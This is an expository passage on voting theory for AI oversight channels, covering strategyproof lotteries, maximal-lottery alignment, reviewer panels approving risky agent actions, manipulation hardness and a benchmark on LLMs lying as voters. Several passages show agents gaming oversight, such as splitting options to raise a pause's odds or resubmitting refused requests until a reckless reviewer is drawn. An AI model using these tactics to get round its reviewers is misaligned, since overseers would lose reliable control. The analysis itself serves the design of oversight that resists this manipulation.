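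Developers can implement a random ballot without an actual draw by training one language model to have the same average effects. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* likens a language model before fine-tuning to a random ballot among the people who wrote its training text, weighted by how much each of them wrote. If the comparison is right, people could gain influence over such a model by writing more, and a guarantee against false reports would not prevent that.

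### Lotteries that count second choices

Giving up unanimity makes room for less extreme lotteries. Barberà (1979), in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework*, examined how majority voting and positional scores, such as Borda points, work when chance is involved. In one such lottery, each option's probability is its share of all the Borda points. The panel of five from the earlier example hands out 15 points in total, which gives these odds:

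| | Continue | Pause | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 8/15 | 7/15 | 0 |
| After the earlier false report | 7/15 | 7/15 | 1/15 |

Under the ordinary Borda count, ranking continue last helped the reviewer because it removed the one point by which continue was winning. In the lottery, every point adds the same 1/15 to an option's chance of being chosen. The lie leaves the chance of a pause unchanged and moves 1/15 from the reviewer's second choice to their last, so the reviewer is worse off.

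*Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (Procaccia, 2010) gives a short proof that no reviewer can gain by lying. The lottery is equivalent to drawing a reviewer at random, then choosing their first-ranked option with probability 2/3 and their second-ranked option with probability 1/3. A reviewer's ranking matters only if they are drawn, and in that case they do best by ranking honestly, because this gives the largest probability to their favourite and the next largest to their second choice.

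If a reviewer learned that the draw had selected them and that their second-ranked option would win, they would rank their favourite second. The channel can avoid this by drawing a reviewer and two of the three options, then choosing whichever of the two that reviewer ranks higher. Ranking honestly is then best even for a reviewer who knows the result of the draw. The overall odds stay the same, because a reviewer's favourite wins in two of the three possible pairs and their second choice wins in the other.

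The table compares three strategyproof lotteries, with odds in the order continue, pause, roll back.

| | Panel of five, honest reports | Three rank continue, pause, roll back; two rank the reverse | All five rank continue, pause, roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 3/5, 2/5, 0 | 3/5, 0, 2/5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Borda lottery | 8/15, 7/15, 0 | 2/5, 1/3, 4/15 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |

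In the middle column, only the random ballot gives no chance to pausing, everyone's second choice. In the last column, only the random ballot follows the panel's unanimous wish.

Like the Borda count, the Borda lottery is also vulnerable to near-duplicate options. When the agent splits "pause" into a one-hour and a two-hour pause, as in the earlier example, the two versions get 12 and 7 of the 30 points. The total chance of a pause rises from 7/15 to 19/30, although nobody's opinion has changed. Under a random ballot, that chance stays at 2/5.

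### What honest reporting costs

Procaccia mainly asks how closely a strategyproof lottery can imitate a standard voting rule. He measures this by dividing the expected score of the lottery's winner by the highest score of any option. On the panel of five, the Borda lottery's winner has an expected score of about 7.5 and the best score is 8, so the ratio is 94%. The ratio guaranteed across all profiles is much lower, as the table shows for m options.

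| Standard rule | What an option's score counts | Best ratio a strategyproof lottery can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Reviewers who rank it first | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√m |
| Borda | Rivals ranked below it, over all reviewers | Close to 1/2 when m is large |
| Copeland | Rivals it beats head to head | Close to 1/2 when m is large |
| Maximin | Its supporters in its worst head-to-head contest | At most a constant times 1/m |

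A guarantee of half the best Borda score is modest, because picking an option at random, without looking at any reports, already provides it. By Procaccia's formula, the Borda lottery guarantees about 56% of that score with ten options and 50.5% with a hundred.

The proof of the Borda limit constructs ballots for which a strategyproof lottery usually misses a popular option. Each reviewer ranks that option somewhere in their top √m places, and the other options rotate through the remaining places, so each of those has only about half as many points. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof rule can only consult one ballot or compare two fixed options. One ballot does not reveal which of its top √m options is the popular one, and a randomly chosen pair will probably not include it.

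Procaccia concedes that it is "difficult to argue" that these results get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The ratios are worst cases, so they give little indication of how a lottery would do on a panel with three options and broad agreement. The paper also points out that the lotteries have merits the ratios don't measure. For example, a majority vote on a random pair, unlike a blind draw, never selects an option that loses to every rival.

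According to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), a strategyproof lottery over m options also cannot guarantee a probability above 2/m to a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every rival head to head. A majority vote on a random pair reaches this limit, because the Condorcet winner wins whenever it is in the pair. The probability is two-thirds with three options but only a fifth with ten. For some sets of rankings, any lottery that reaches the limit must also sometimes choose an option that everyone ranks below another. With three options, the chance of this is at least 1/3, the same as the chance of a pause on the unanimous panel above.

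If the panel could count on having a Condorcet winner, it would not need to randomize. Brandt and colleagues cite strong evidence that real elections usually have one. They prove that, for an odd number of reviewers, always choosing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof as long as every profile that can arise has one. The only other strategyproof rules under which any option can win with certainty are dictatorships and mixtures of dictatorships with this rule. But the result also requires that no false report can create a cycle, and a channel that accepts every ranking cannot ensure that.

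A designer who tolerates small incentives to lie has more freedom. In *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, Birrell and Pass show that an approximately strategyproof lottery can approximate any deterministic voting rule. They also prove limits on how close the approximation can be for a given incentive to lie.

### Maximal lotteries and the incentive to lie

Some researchers want to use chance in AI training for a different reason, which is that majority preferences can form cycles. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is a *maximal lottery* if, for every other lottery q,

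the sum over all x and y of p(x) × M(x, y) × q(y) is at least 0.

In other words, in a head-to-head vote, an option drawn from p does at least as well on average as an option drawn from any other lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty. If three options beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each is chosen with probability one third.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes that developers replace standard RLHF with methods that approximate this lottery. One such family, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model so that people prefer its responses at least half the time against any rival model. The researchers trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons between colours. In the earlier example, where red wins the Borda count but a majority ranks blue first, standard RLHF produced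 a model that almost always answered red, while the alternative produced one that answered blue. When preferences formed a cycle, RLHF led the model to one arbitrary colour, while the alternative gave each colour about a third of the time. All the simulated people were honest, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would gain by lying.

Halpern and colleagues report that, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, maximal lotteries also have essentially the smallest worst-case welfare loss of any method that uses only anonymous comparisons. This guarantee, too, assumes that people report their comparisons honestly.

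Gibbard's theorem shows that maximal lotteries cannot be strategyproof in general. Because they respect unanimity, they could be strategyproof only if they were random ballots, but a random ballot gives every reviewer's favourite some chance of winning and a maximal lottery often does not. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives an example in which five-sixths of voters rank one option first. The maximal lottery chooses that option for certain, while a random ballot picks the minority's favourite a sixth of the time.

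A voter can gain by lying under the maximal lottery, as the cycle from the earlier discussion of sequential votes shows. If everyone votes honestly, the lottery gives each option a one-third chance. Ben, who ranks continue first, pause second and roll back third, can again make pause win for certain by falsely putting it first. Suppose he values continue at 1, pause at v and roll back at 0. The honest lottery is worth (1 + v)/3 to him and a certain pause is worth v, so he gains by lying if v is above 1/2.

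*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* states that nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery in a profile with a strict Condorcet winner. This is true only under a weaker definition than Gibbard's, in which a lie counts as manipulation only if it benefits the reviewer under every set of values consistent with their ranking. Suppose that, from best to worst, Ann ranks continue, pause, roll back; Ben ranks pause, roll back, continue; and Cara ranks roll back, pause, continue. Pause beats both rivals and wins for certain. If Cara falsely puts pause last, she creates a cycle, and each option gets a one-third chance. She prefers this if she values a pause at less than halfway between her last choice and her first. But any lie that gives roll back a chance also risks her last choice, because she already ranks roll back above pause and can't make it win that contest by lying.

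### One reckless reviewer out of nine

Randomness does little harm when a chatbot names a colour, but it can be unacceptable when an agent asks permission to do something dangerous. Suppose one of nine reviewers would always approve a certain dangerous action and the other eight would always refuse. A majority vote would never approve it, but a random ballot would approve it with probability 1/9 each time. Over ten independent decisions, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (8/9)^10, or about 69%.

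The random ballot has no offsetting benefit, because a majority vote between approving and refusing is already strategyproof. Randomizing can improve incentives only when there are three or more possible outcomes.

Drawing one reviewer to decide all ten requests would reduce the chance of any approval to 1/9, although the expected number of approvals would stay the same. This helps if a single approval would do most of the damage, but not if the agent can resubmit a refused request and trigger a new draw, since enough attempts will eventually reach the reckless reviewer. A channel that uses lotteries therefore needs to make refusals binding and prevent whoever runs the draw from repeating it until they like the result.

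With three outcomes, the less extreme lotteries can overrule a unanimous panel. If all nine reviewers rank rollback first, the Borda lottery still leaves a one-third chance that the agent continues or only pauses. A majority vote on a random pair leaves the same chance, because one of the three possible pairs excludes rollback. If an accident followed such a result, an engineer would have to explain that the channel overruled the reviewers so that they would have no reason to misreport their rankings.

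Letting reviewers exclude dangerous options by majority vote before a random ballot would give them a reason to lie about which options are dangerous. Gibbard considered the hope that votes could select a few good options and chance could choose among them, and the theorem rules it out. Suppose Ann and Ben honestly consider continuing safe, Cara does not, and all three consider pausing safe and a rollback unsafe. Continuing and pausing both pass. Ann prefers continuing, while Ben and Cara prefer pausing, so a random ballot pauses the agent two-thirds of the time. If Ben falsely calls continuing unsafe, only pausing passes, and the agent is certain to be paused.

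The repair does work if the exclusions don't depend on the reviewers' reports. A written policy could forbid certain irreversible actions in advance, and a random ballot among the remaining options would still be strategyproof. The people who write the policy would then make the decisions that matter most for safety.

### Drawing a panel that votes by majority

A channel could also draw three of the nine reviewers at random and let them decide by majority, instead of following one randomly drawn report. A single reckless reviewer then cannot get the dangerous action approved. The table shows the probability that a single request is approved when more reviewers are reckless.

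| Reckless reviewers out of nine | Random ballot | Random panel of three | Majority of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 22% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 23% | 0% |
| 4 | 44% | 40% | 0% |

With small panels, the risk still builds up over repeated requests. If two reviewers are reckless and each request gets a new panel, the chance that at least one of ten requests is approved is about 58%. A panel of five would reduce that chance to zero, because two people cannot form a majority of five. The reason to draw a panel is to save the other reviewers' time, and the panel's size determines how much safety is lost in exchange.

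Drawing a panel does not by itself change whether members have a reason to lie. With two outcomes, they have none, whether a drawn panel votes or all nine members do. With three outcomes, their incentives depend on the panel's voting rule. If a panel of three uses the Borda count, for example, a member who prefers pause can sometimes gain by ranking continue last, just as on the panel of five.

Collecting everyone's rankings before the draw makes it harder to plan a lie, because reviewers do not know whose rankings will count, but it does not remove the incentive to lie. If a reviewer who prefers "pause" knows that all the others rank "roll back" last, ranking "continue" last can help "pause" win on some panels and cannot cause a rollback on any.

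Drawing reviewers at random reduces their opportunity to make deals. Two reviewers who agree to support each other's favourites cannot be sure that they will serve together, and announcing the members late leaves them little time to bargain. The draw also affects how hard it is for an outsider to sway the people who will decide, but that is separate from whether those people report honestly.

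## The case for making manipulation hard to compute

A channel that applies a fixed rule will give somebody a reason to lie in some profile, but they still have to work out which lie to tell. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed using the difficulty of this calculation as an obstacle to manipulation. They accepted the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and looked for a rule under which anyone can find the winner quickly, but finding a profitable false report could take impractically long. They compared this to cryptography, where a message should be easy for the intended reader to decode but hard for an eavesdropper.

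Bartholdi and colleagues assume that the manipulator has limited time to compute but knows how all the other reviewers will vote. The manipulator picks a target option and tries to work out whether submitting any ranking would make it win. A reviewer who can do this for every option they prefer to the one that would win if they voted honestly can tell whether lying would help. Real reviewers rarely know so much, but Bartholdi and colleagues thought that a defence should rest on cautious assumptions.

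### What makes a problem NP-hard

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If an algorithm takes n² steps, doubling the input quadruples the work, but if it takes 2^n steps, adding a single item doubles the work. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed "yes" is easy to check. Manipulation belongs to NP whenever winners are easy to compute, because checking a proposed ranking only requires counting the votes once.

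A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. It is *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. Researchers show that a new problem is NP-hard by finding an efficient way to translate every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one.

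### A short method that manipulates many rules

Bartholdi and colleagues first showed that many familiar rules offer no such protection. A reviewer can use a greedy algorithm, which fills in the ballot from the top and never revises a choice:

1. Put the target first.
2. Look for a remaining option that can take the next place without stopping the target from winning.
3. If there is one, put it there and repeat step 2. If there is none, no ranking will make the target win.

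In the five-reviewer Borda example, the other four reviewers give continue 7 points, pause 5 and roll back 0. The manipulator wants pause to win, so the algorithm ranks it first, which brings it to 7 points. Ranking continue second would give it 8 points and put it ahead of pause, so the algorithm ranks roll back second, which gives it only 1. Continue goes last and stays at 7, and pause wins the tie. This ranking is the false report described earlier.

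With m options, this takes at most m(m − 1)/2 checks, far fewer than the number of possible rankings.

| Options | Possible rankings | Most checks the greedy algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 720 | 15 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 45 |
| 20 | About 2.4 × 10^18 | 190 |

The algorithm works for any rule that gives each option a score, picks the highest-scoring one, and never lowers an option's score when a reviewer ranks it above more of the others. To see why, suppose the algorithm gets stuck even though some ballot would make the target win. Let u be the unplaced option that this winning ballot ranks highest. The winning ballot puts u above all the other unplaced options. If the algorithm put u in the next free place on its own ballot, u would be above only those options, so its score would be no higher than on the winning ballot. The target's score would be no lower, because the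 algorithm ranks it first. The target would therefore still beat u, so the algorithm could have placed u and was not stuck.

Plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin all satisfy these conditions. Maximin, also called Minimax, judges each option by its worst head-to-head result. The same algorithm can also manipulate combinations of rules. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of a score that adds one third of the Borda count, one fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score.

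### A tie-break that defeats the greedy algorithm

Bartholdi and colleagues found that manipulation is hard to compute under a voting rule called *second-order Copeland*. Each option's score is the number of rivals it beats head to head. If options tie, the winner is the one whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Chess federations have used similar tie-breaks in tournaments.

The greedy algorithm fails here because helping one option can help others. If a reviewer's ballot lets x beat y, x gains a point, which also adds a point to the tie-break total of every option that has beaten x. The reviewer therefore cannot judge one placement without knowing the rest of the ballot.

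The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas. A formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Bartholdi and colleagues used a version in which each variable appears in exactly four clauses, and translated it into an election as follows.

- Each clause becomes an option, and each variable becomes two, such as "A" and "not A". The target and some padding complete the list.
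- The other voters' ballots leave each variable's two options exactly tied. They decide every other contest by two votes, so the manipulator's ballot settles only the tied pairs.
- The target and the clause options share first place on the main score. On the tie-break, each clause option is 3 points behind the target.
- Each clause option has beaten the three variable options that appear in its clause. It gains a tie-break point for each of those three that wins its own pair, so it catches up with the target only if all three win.

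We now count the loser of each pair as true. The target wins outright exactly when every clause contains at least one loser, which makes every clause true. A reviewer with an efficient way to find the right ballot could therefore solve this version of 3-SAT efficiently, and with it every other problem in NP.

The elections in this proof are far larger than an incident panel. In the paper's construction, a formula with only three variables becomes an election with 132 options and more than 17,000 voters, yet the manipulator still has only eight ways to settle the tied pairs. The election would need 1,302 options for that number to reach about a billion.

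### Instant runoff and weighted coalitions

There are also hardness results for single transferable vote, a much more widely used rule. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice, and is known as instant runoff when it elects one winner. Endriss (2009), in *Complexity of Voting*, credits Bartholdi and Orlin with proving in 1991 that manipulating it is NP-complete. A ballot can change which option goes out in a close round, and each elimination changes the counts in later rounds.

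These results need the number of options to grow, because a single reviewer facing a short list can try every ranking. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) cites several proofs that coordinating a coalition's ballots is NP-hard under some rules even when the number of options is fixed. Other researchers have proved similar results about bribing voters.

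Voting weights can make manipulation hard for coalitions to compute. Suppose reviewers have different weights and each votes against one option. The option with the least weight against it wins, and ties go to the more cautious option. Five reviewers with weights 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 want a rollback. The others have put a weight of 15 against rollback and none against continuing or pausing. The coalition succeeds only if it puts at least 15 against each of those two options. Its total weight is 30, so it must split exactly in half, for example with 8 and 7 against continuing and 6, 5 and 4 against pausing. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete.

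Five people can split into two groups in only 16 ways, so this coalition could find the answer by hand. A larger coalition could still find it easily if the weights were small whole numbers, because a program can keep a list of the possible totals. In this example, no total can exceed 30. The hard cases need many members whose weights are very long numbers, so a panel that gives its safety lead two votes and everyone else one is far from a hard case.

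### What the refuted hypothesis changes

NP-hardness alone does not determine how long the hardest cases take to solve. To get concrete running times, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

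AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's algorithm. The exponent in its running time grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

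The NP-hardness results about voting still hold, because their proofs only translate one problem into another and don't rely on the hypothesis. An efficient way to manipulate second-order Copeland would still give an efficient way to solve every problem in NP, and nobody yet knows whether that is possible.

The argument for a lower bound on running time, however, no longer works. The translation for second-order Copeland produces about 43 options per variable, so the hypothesis, together with standard results about 3-SAT, would have implied that the worst cases take a number of steps exponential in the number of options. That conclusion may still be true, since, as the Computational Complexity post points out, a false premise does not make its implications false.

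The new algorithm does not automatically speed up manipulation either. Translating another problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the saving disappears. Fortnow's example is Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The best algorithms for Subset Sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, and the coalition's problem of splitting its weights evenly is a special case of it.

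The refutation makes no difference for any election that people could hold. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Why a small panel gets no protection

A reviewer on a panel with six options has 720 rankings to try. A short program can work out the result of each one almost instantly under any rule, even one that is hard to manipulate in theory. Ten options still give fewer than four million rankings. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that any rule with easily computed winners is easy to manipulate when there are few options.

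They also conceded that manipulable profiles might be rare, that real preferences might have a structure that makes lies easy to find, and that rules of thumb might work well even where no efficient algorithm always succeeds. They answered these objections to their proposal by pointing out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is also a worst-case result and doesn't establish how many profiles reviewers can manipulate. This is a fair reply to someone who treats that theorem as a disaster, but it is less useful to a designer, who needs manipulation to be hard to compute in the cases where reviewers would otherwise lie.

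Even when manipulation is hard to compute, reviewers might vote dishonestly. A reviewer who cannot calculate the best lie can still follow a simple rule, such as always ranking their favorite option's main rival last. When all five reviewers did this in the earlier Borda example, the totals greatly overstated support for a rollback.

Channels that don't use voting can be easy to manipulate too, as the program that found a misleading robot demonstration showed.

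### How rare manipulable profiles can be

Worst-case hardness would matter less if a randomly chosen profile were usually easy to manipulate. To study this, researchers have proved lower bounds on how often false reports succeed, assuming that each reviewer's ranking is drawn independently and that all rankings are equally likely. They define a rule's distance from dictatorship, ε, as the share of all profiles in which the winner would have to change to make the rule dictatorial.

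Friedgut and colleagues proved the first general result, for three options. They define a reviewer's *manipulation power* as the chance that, in a random profile, replacing the reviewer's true ranking with a random one gives them a result they prefer. If a rule is at least ε away from both dictatorships and two-outcome rules, the reviewers' manipulation powers add up to at least a constant times ε^6. For *neutral* rules, which treat all options alike, the bound improves to a constant times ε². Neither bound shrinks as reviewers join, so at least one of n reviewers has a power of at least a constant divided by n. According to the paper, the constant in the general bound is so small that it matters only in the limit, but the one for neutral rules is reasonable.

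The proof is similar to Gibbard's original argument from Arrow's theorem, but with small probabilities in place of impossibilities. If false reports rarely succeed, the choice between two options can depend only slightly on how reviewers rank the third. Friedgut and colleagues use this to build a collective ranking that compares each pair separately and rarely produces a cycle. Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem then show that such a ranking must be close to a dictatorship or almost always put the same option at the top or bottom.

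With three options, this result has no bearing on computational difficulty, since a reviewer has only six rankings to try. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended it to neutral rules with q ≥ 4 options. If a rule is at least ε from every dictatorship, the share of profiles in which some reviewer can gain by lying is at least

ε² / (10^4 × n³ × q^30).

In every profile counted in this bound, a reviewer can gain by rearranging four neighbouring options on their ballot. With 20 options, a reviewer who tries only such changes has at most 17 × 24 = 408 ballots to check, instead of 2.4 × 10^18. The bound also shrinks only polynomially as n and q grow. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness cannot completely hide opportunities to manipulate.

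For a panel of nine with four options and ε = 0.1, however, the bound is only about 1.2 × 10^-27, far below the one profile in 24^9 (about 4 × 10^-13) that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already guarantees. The table compares the two bounds for larger groups with the same number of options and the same ε.

| Reviewers | One profile out of all possible profiles | Bound of Isaksson and colleagues |
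|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 × 10^-13 | 1 × 10^-27 |
| 21 | 1 × 10^-29 | 9 × 10^-29 |
| 100 | 1 × 10^-138 | 9 × 10^-31 |

With 100 reviewers, the new bound shows that manipulation cannot be as rare as the old theorem allowed, but with nine it adds nothing. Isaksson and colleagues' second bound, which is better for few options, gives about 3 × 10^-12 for the panel of nine. Under a neutral rule, renaming the four options in one manipulable profile produces 24 manipulable profiles. This simple argument gives a stronger bound of about 9 × 10^-12 of all profiles.

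Many oversight channels are not neutral. The panel of five, for example, settles ties in favour of the more cautious option. Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the assumption and proved a bound for any rule with k ≥ 3 options that is at least ε from every strategyproof rule:

ε^15 / (10^39 × n^67 × k^166).

For nine reviewers, four options and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 10^-218. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. They wanted to prove that the share shrinks only polynomially, which rules out exponential protection for large elections and many options.

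The true share on a small panel can be many orders of magnitude higher. Suppose the panel of five uses plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the more cautious option. A reviewer can then gain by lying only if the first places split 2–2–1. Somebody can gain in 1,800 of the 7,776 profiles, or 23%. In most of these, the one reviewer who supports the least popular option can tip the result by voting for their second choice.

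That figure also assumes random rankings, which Friedgut and colleagues give as one reason why their theorem and its extensions leave some hope for the hardness proposal. Engineers who read the same logs will tend to agree, and when they agree, they have few opportunities to gain by lying. Another reason is that the opportunities covered by the theorems might belong to a few reviewers, while most reviewers have none that they could find efficiently.

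### Neural networks that learned to lie

Researchers can test how hard a voting rule is to manipulate in practice by training neural networks to manipulate it. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) did this in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* for committee-sized elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. They trained over 100,000 networks of 26 sizes against eight voting rules. Each network received one voter's values for the options and limited information about the election, then chose a ranking to submit. All the other voters submitted their true rankings.

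The networks saw one of six kinds of information:

- the number of first places each option had;
- the order of the options by first places;
- the winner of each head-to-head contest;
- the winners and the exact margins;
- the winners and the order of the margins by size;
- the option or options that would win if everyone were honest.

The researchers measured a network's average gain over honest voting, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst options. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot and always chose the best response. They generated some elections by drawing each voter's values at random and others with the Mallows model, which makes voters' rankings resemble each other. In a third kind, they placed voters and options on a plane, and voters preferred nearby options.

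Borda was highly manipulable even with limited information, and learning to exploit it took a smaller network than some other rules required. Black's rule, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda, shared some of this weakness. Instant runoff resisted networks with limited information well, although the ideal manipulator gained more by manipulating it than by manipulating some other rules.

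Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant to manipulation overall. Suppose four of nine reviewers rank pause first, then roll back, then continue. Three rank continue first, then pause, then roll back. The other two rank roll back first, then continue, then pause. Pause beats roll back by 7 to 2, roll back beats continue by 6 to 3, and continue beats pause by 5 to 4. Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest, which is pause. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle and picks the option that no remaining majority defeats, which is also pause.

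A rule that resists manipulation is not necessarily strategyproof. One of the two reviewers who rank pause last could falsely rank continue first. Roll back would then beat continue by only 5 to 4, and continue and pause would tie under both rules. If a coin flip settled the tie, as in the experiment, that reviewer would have an even chance of getting their second choice instead of their last. The networks rarely gained from such false rankings. In the elections on a plane, even the best ones could not learn to gain by misreporting under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates every option with a below-average Borda score.

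In the other two kinds of election, the networks learned to profit against Nanson's rule, although manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of options can grow. The experiment stopped at six options, so it doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, but it shows that we can infer little from the theorem about small committees. With more options, an ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks captured a smaller share of those gains. This may mean that longer ballots give some practical protection, but the method couldn't be used to test more than six options because it treats every possible ranking as a separate answer.

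The kind of information mattered more than the amount. In two of the three kinds of election, large enough networks gained from manipulating all eight rules when they were given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Adding the exact margins helped little, except against Borda and Black's rule. With six options, first-place counts helped against plurality but barely helped against the other rules. An operator who wants to show reviewers a running tally would therefore help manipulators less by publishing first-place counts than by publishing head-to-head results, unless the channel uses plurality.

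The networks also had far more practice than any human reviewer, averaging about 600 rounds of training with 512 elections in each. Holliday and colleagues trained them to act alone, so the results don't show what would happen if several voters learned to manipulate at once.

### A test for language models as voters

Language models already act as reviewers in some channels, and they can apply a voting rule described in words without special training. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing whether such models find profitable false reports. The paper describes the design and gives some baselines, but reports no scores for any language model.

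The benchmark has 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and a version of Copeland. The model receives its own preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break. In exactly half the elections, it could get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences. A program tries every possible ballot to find which ones improve the result for the model and which achieve the best result.

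Each model would face every election under four sets of instructions. One asks for an honest vote, another asks for the best possible winner, a third stresses that honesty matters in collective decisions, and the last casts the model as an expert in voting theory. The planned study would collect 9,600 responses from four model configurations. The scoring separates lies that work from lies that fail, and also counts lies told in elections where no lie could help. These measures could distinguish a model that votes honestly from one that tries to cheat and miscalculates.

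For comparison, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues calculated how often a ballot chosen at random would succeed in the elections where some lie works.

| Rule | Random ballots that improve the result |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.93% |
| Plurality | 26.94% |
| Copeland | 21.72% |
| Approval | 18.65% |
| Borda | 12.81% |
| All five rules | 22.01% |

Borda comes last in the table, although the neural networks manipulated it easily. The two results are compatible because the table covers only elections in which a lie can succeed and measures how many ballots would work, while the networks' results also depended on how often such elections arise and how easily a network could recognise them.

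The benchmark allows models only 256 tokens of output, or roughly 200 words. A low score under that limit would show little about an AI agent that can write and run code. No voter in the benchmark has more than 120 possible ballots, so such an agent could find the best lie by trying them all, as the scoring program does.

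## The case for making false reports costly

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people care only about the outcome, so a false report hurts the person who makes it only if it leads to an outcome they like less. If a channel makes every lie hurt the person who tells it more than it could help them, honesty is their best choice under any voting rule. The harm can come from the consequences of the report itself, from a charge, or from a loss of future influence.

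### Demonstrations that affect the person giving them

The robot model described earlier gives some weight to a demonstration's direct value, and the impossibility remains when this weight is small. In a second paper, from December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues asked what happens when the weight is large.

They first showed that computational difficulty offers no protection here. Because the robot matches the average of the pooled demonstrations, as described earlier, a strategic demonstrator among N should aim for

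N × (their own ideal) − (the sum of everyone else's demonstrations).

Suppose two people show a cleaning robot how to divide ten hours between a kitchen and a workshop, and the robot averages their demonstrations. One wants six hours in the kitchen and knows that the other has demonstrated four. The first person can bring the average to six by demonstrating 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 hours. If no possible demonstration would bring the average to the target, a computer can find the one that brings it closest in polynomial time by solving a least-squares problem with linear constraints.

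The researchers then assumed that each person maximises

β × (value of the demonstration itself) + (value of what the robot does afterwards).

They state that if rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, every mechanism is safe once β exceeds M. For example, with M = 10 and β = 11, a person who demonstrates anything other than their favourite loses at least 11, and the robot can make up at most 10 of that. If rewards need not be whole numbers, β must exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. A gap of 0.1 would raise the threshold in this example to 100.

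This simple argument covers only one-step choices. Over T steps, the robot's behaviour can make up for a loss of up to M × T. With M = 1, β = 2 and T = 10, an honest demonstration worth 10 followed by robot behaviour worth 0 gives a total of 2 × 10 + 0 = 20, while a false one worth 9 followed by behaviour worth 10 gives 2 × 9 + 10 = 28. The argument works again if β exceeds M × T, but even then, someone with two equally good demonstrations can choose between them tactically without losing anything.

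Smaller values of β reduce manipulation without eliminating it. Suppose three team leads each pick one of three permission settings for a coding agent and use it for a trial period. The company then gives everyone the most popular setting, breaking ties at random. Each lead's values for the three settings add up to 1. If the other two vote for a lead's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average. Voting for the second choice makes it win. Lying therefore pays if

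(value of second choice) − 1/3 > β × (value of first choice − value of second choice).

A lead with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gains by lying when β = 0, because lying gives 0.4 and honesty gives only 1/3. When β = 1, honesty gives 0.5 + 1/3 ≈ 0.83 and lying gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the lead does better by being honest.

Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a person's best vote depends on the other votes for 1/3 of all possible values when β = 0, and for 1/9 when β = 1. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3(1 + 2β)) for any β. The share never reaches zero, because some people are almost indifferent between their top two options. It stays high when the trial is relatively short. If the trial lasts a week and the shared setting lasts a year, β is about 0.02 and the share is 32%. In the researchers' simulated grid, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above 100.

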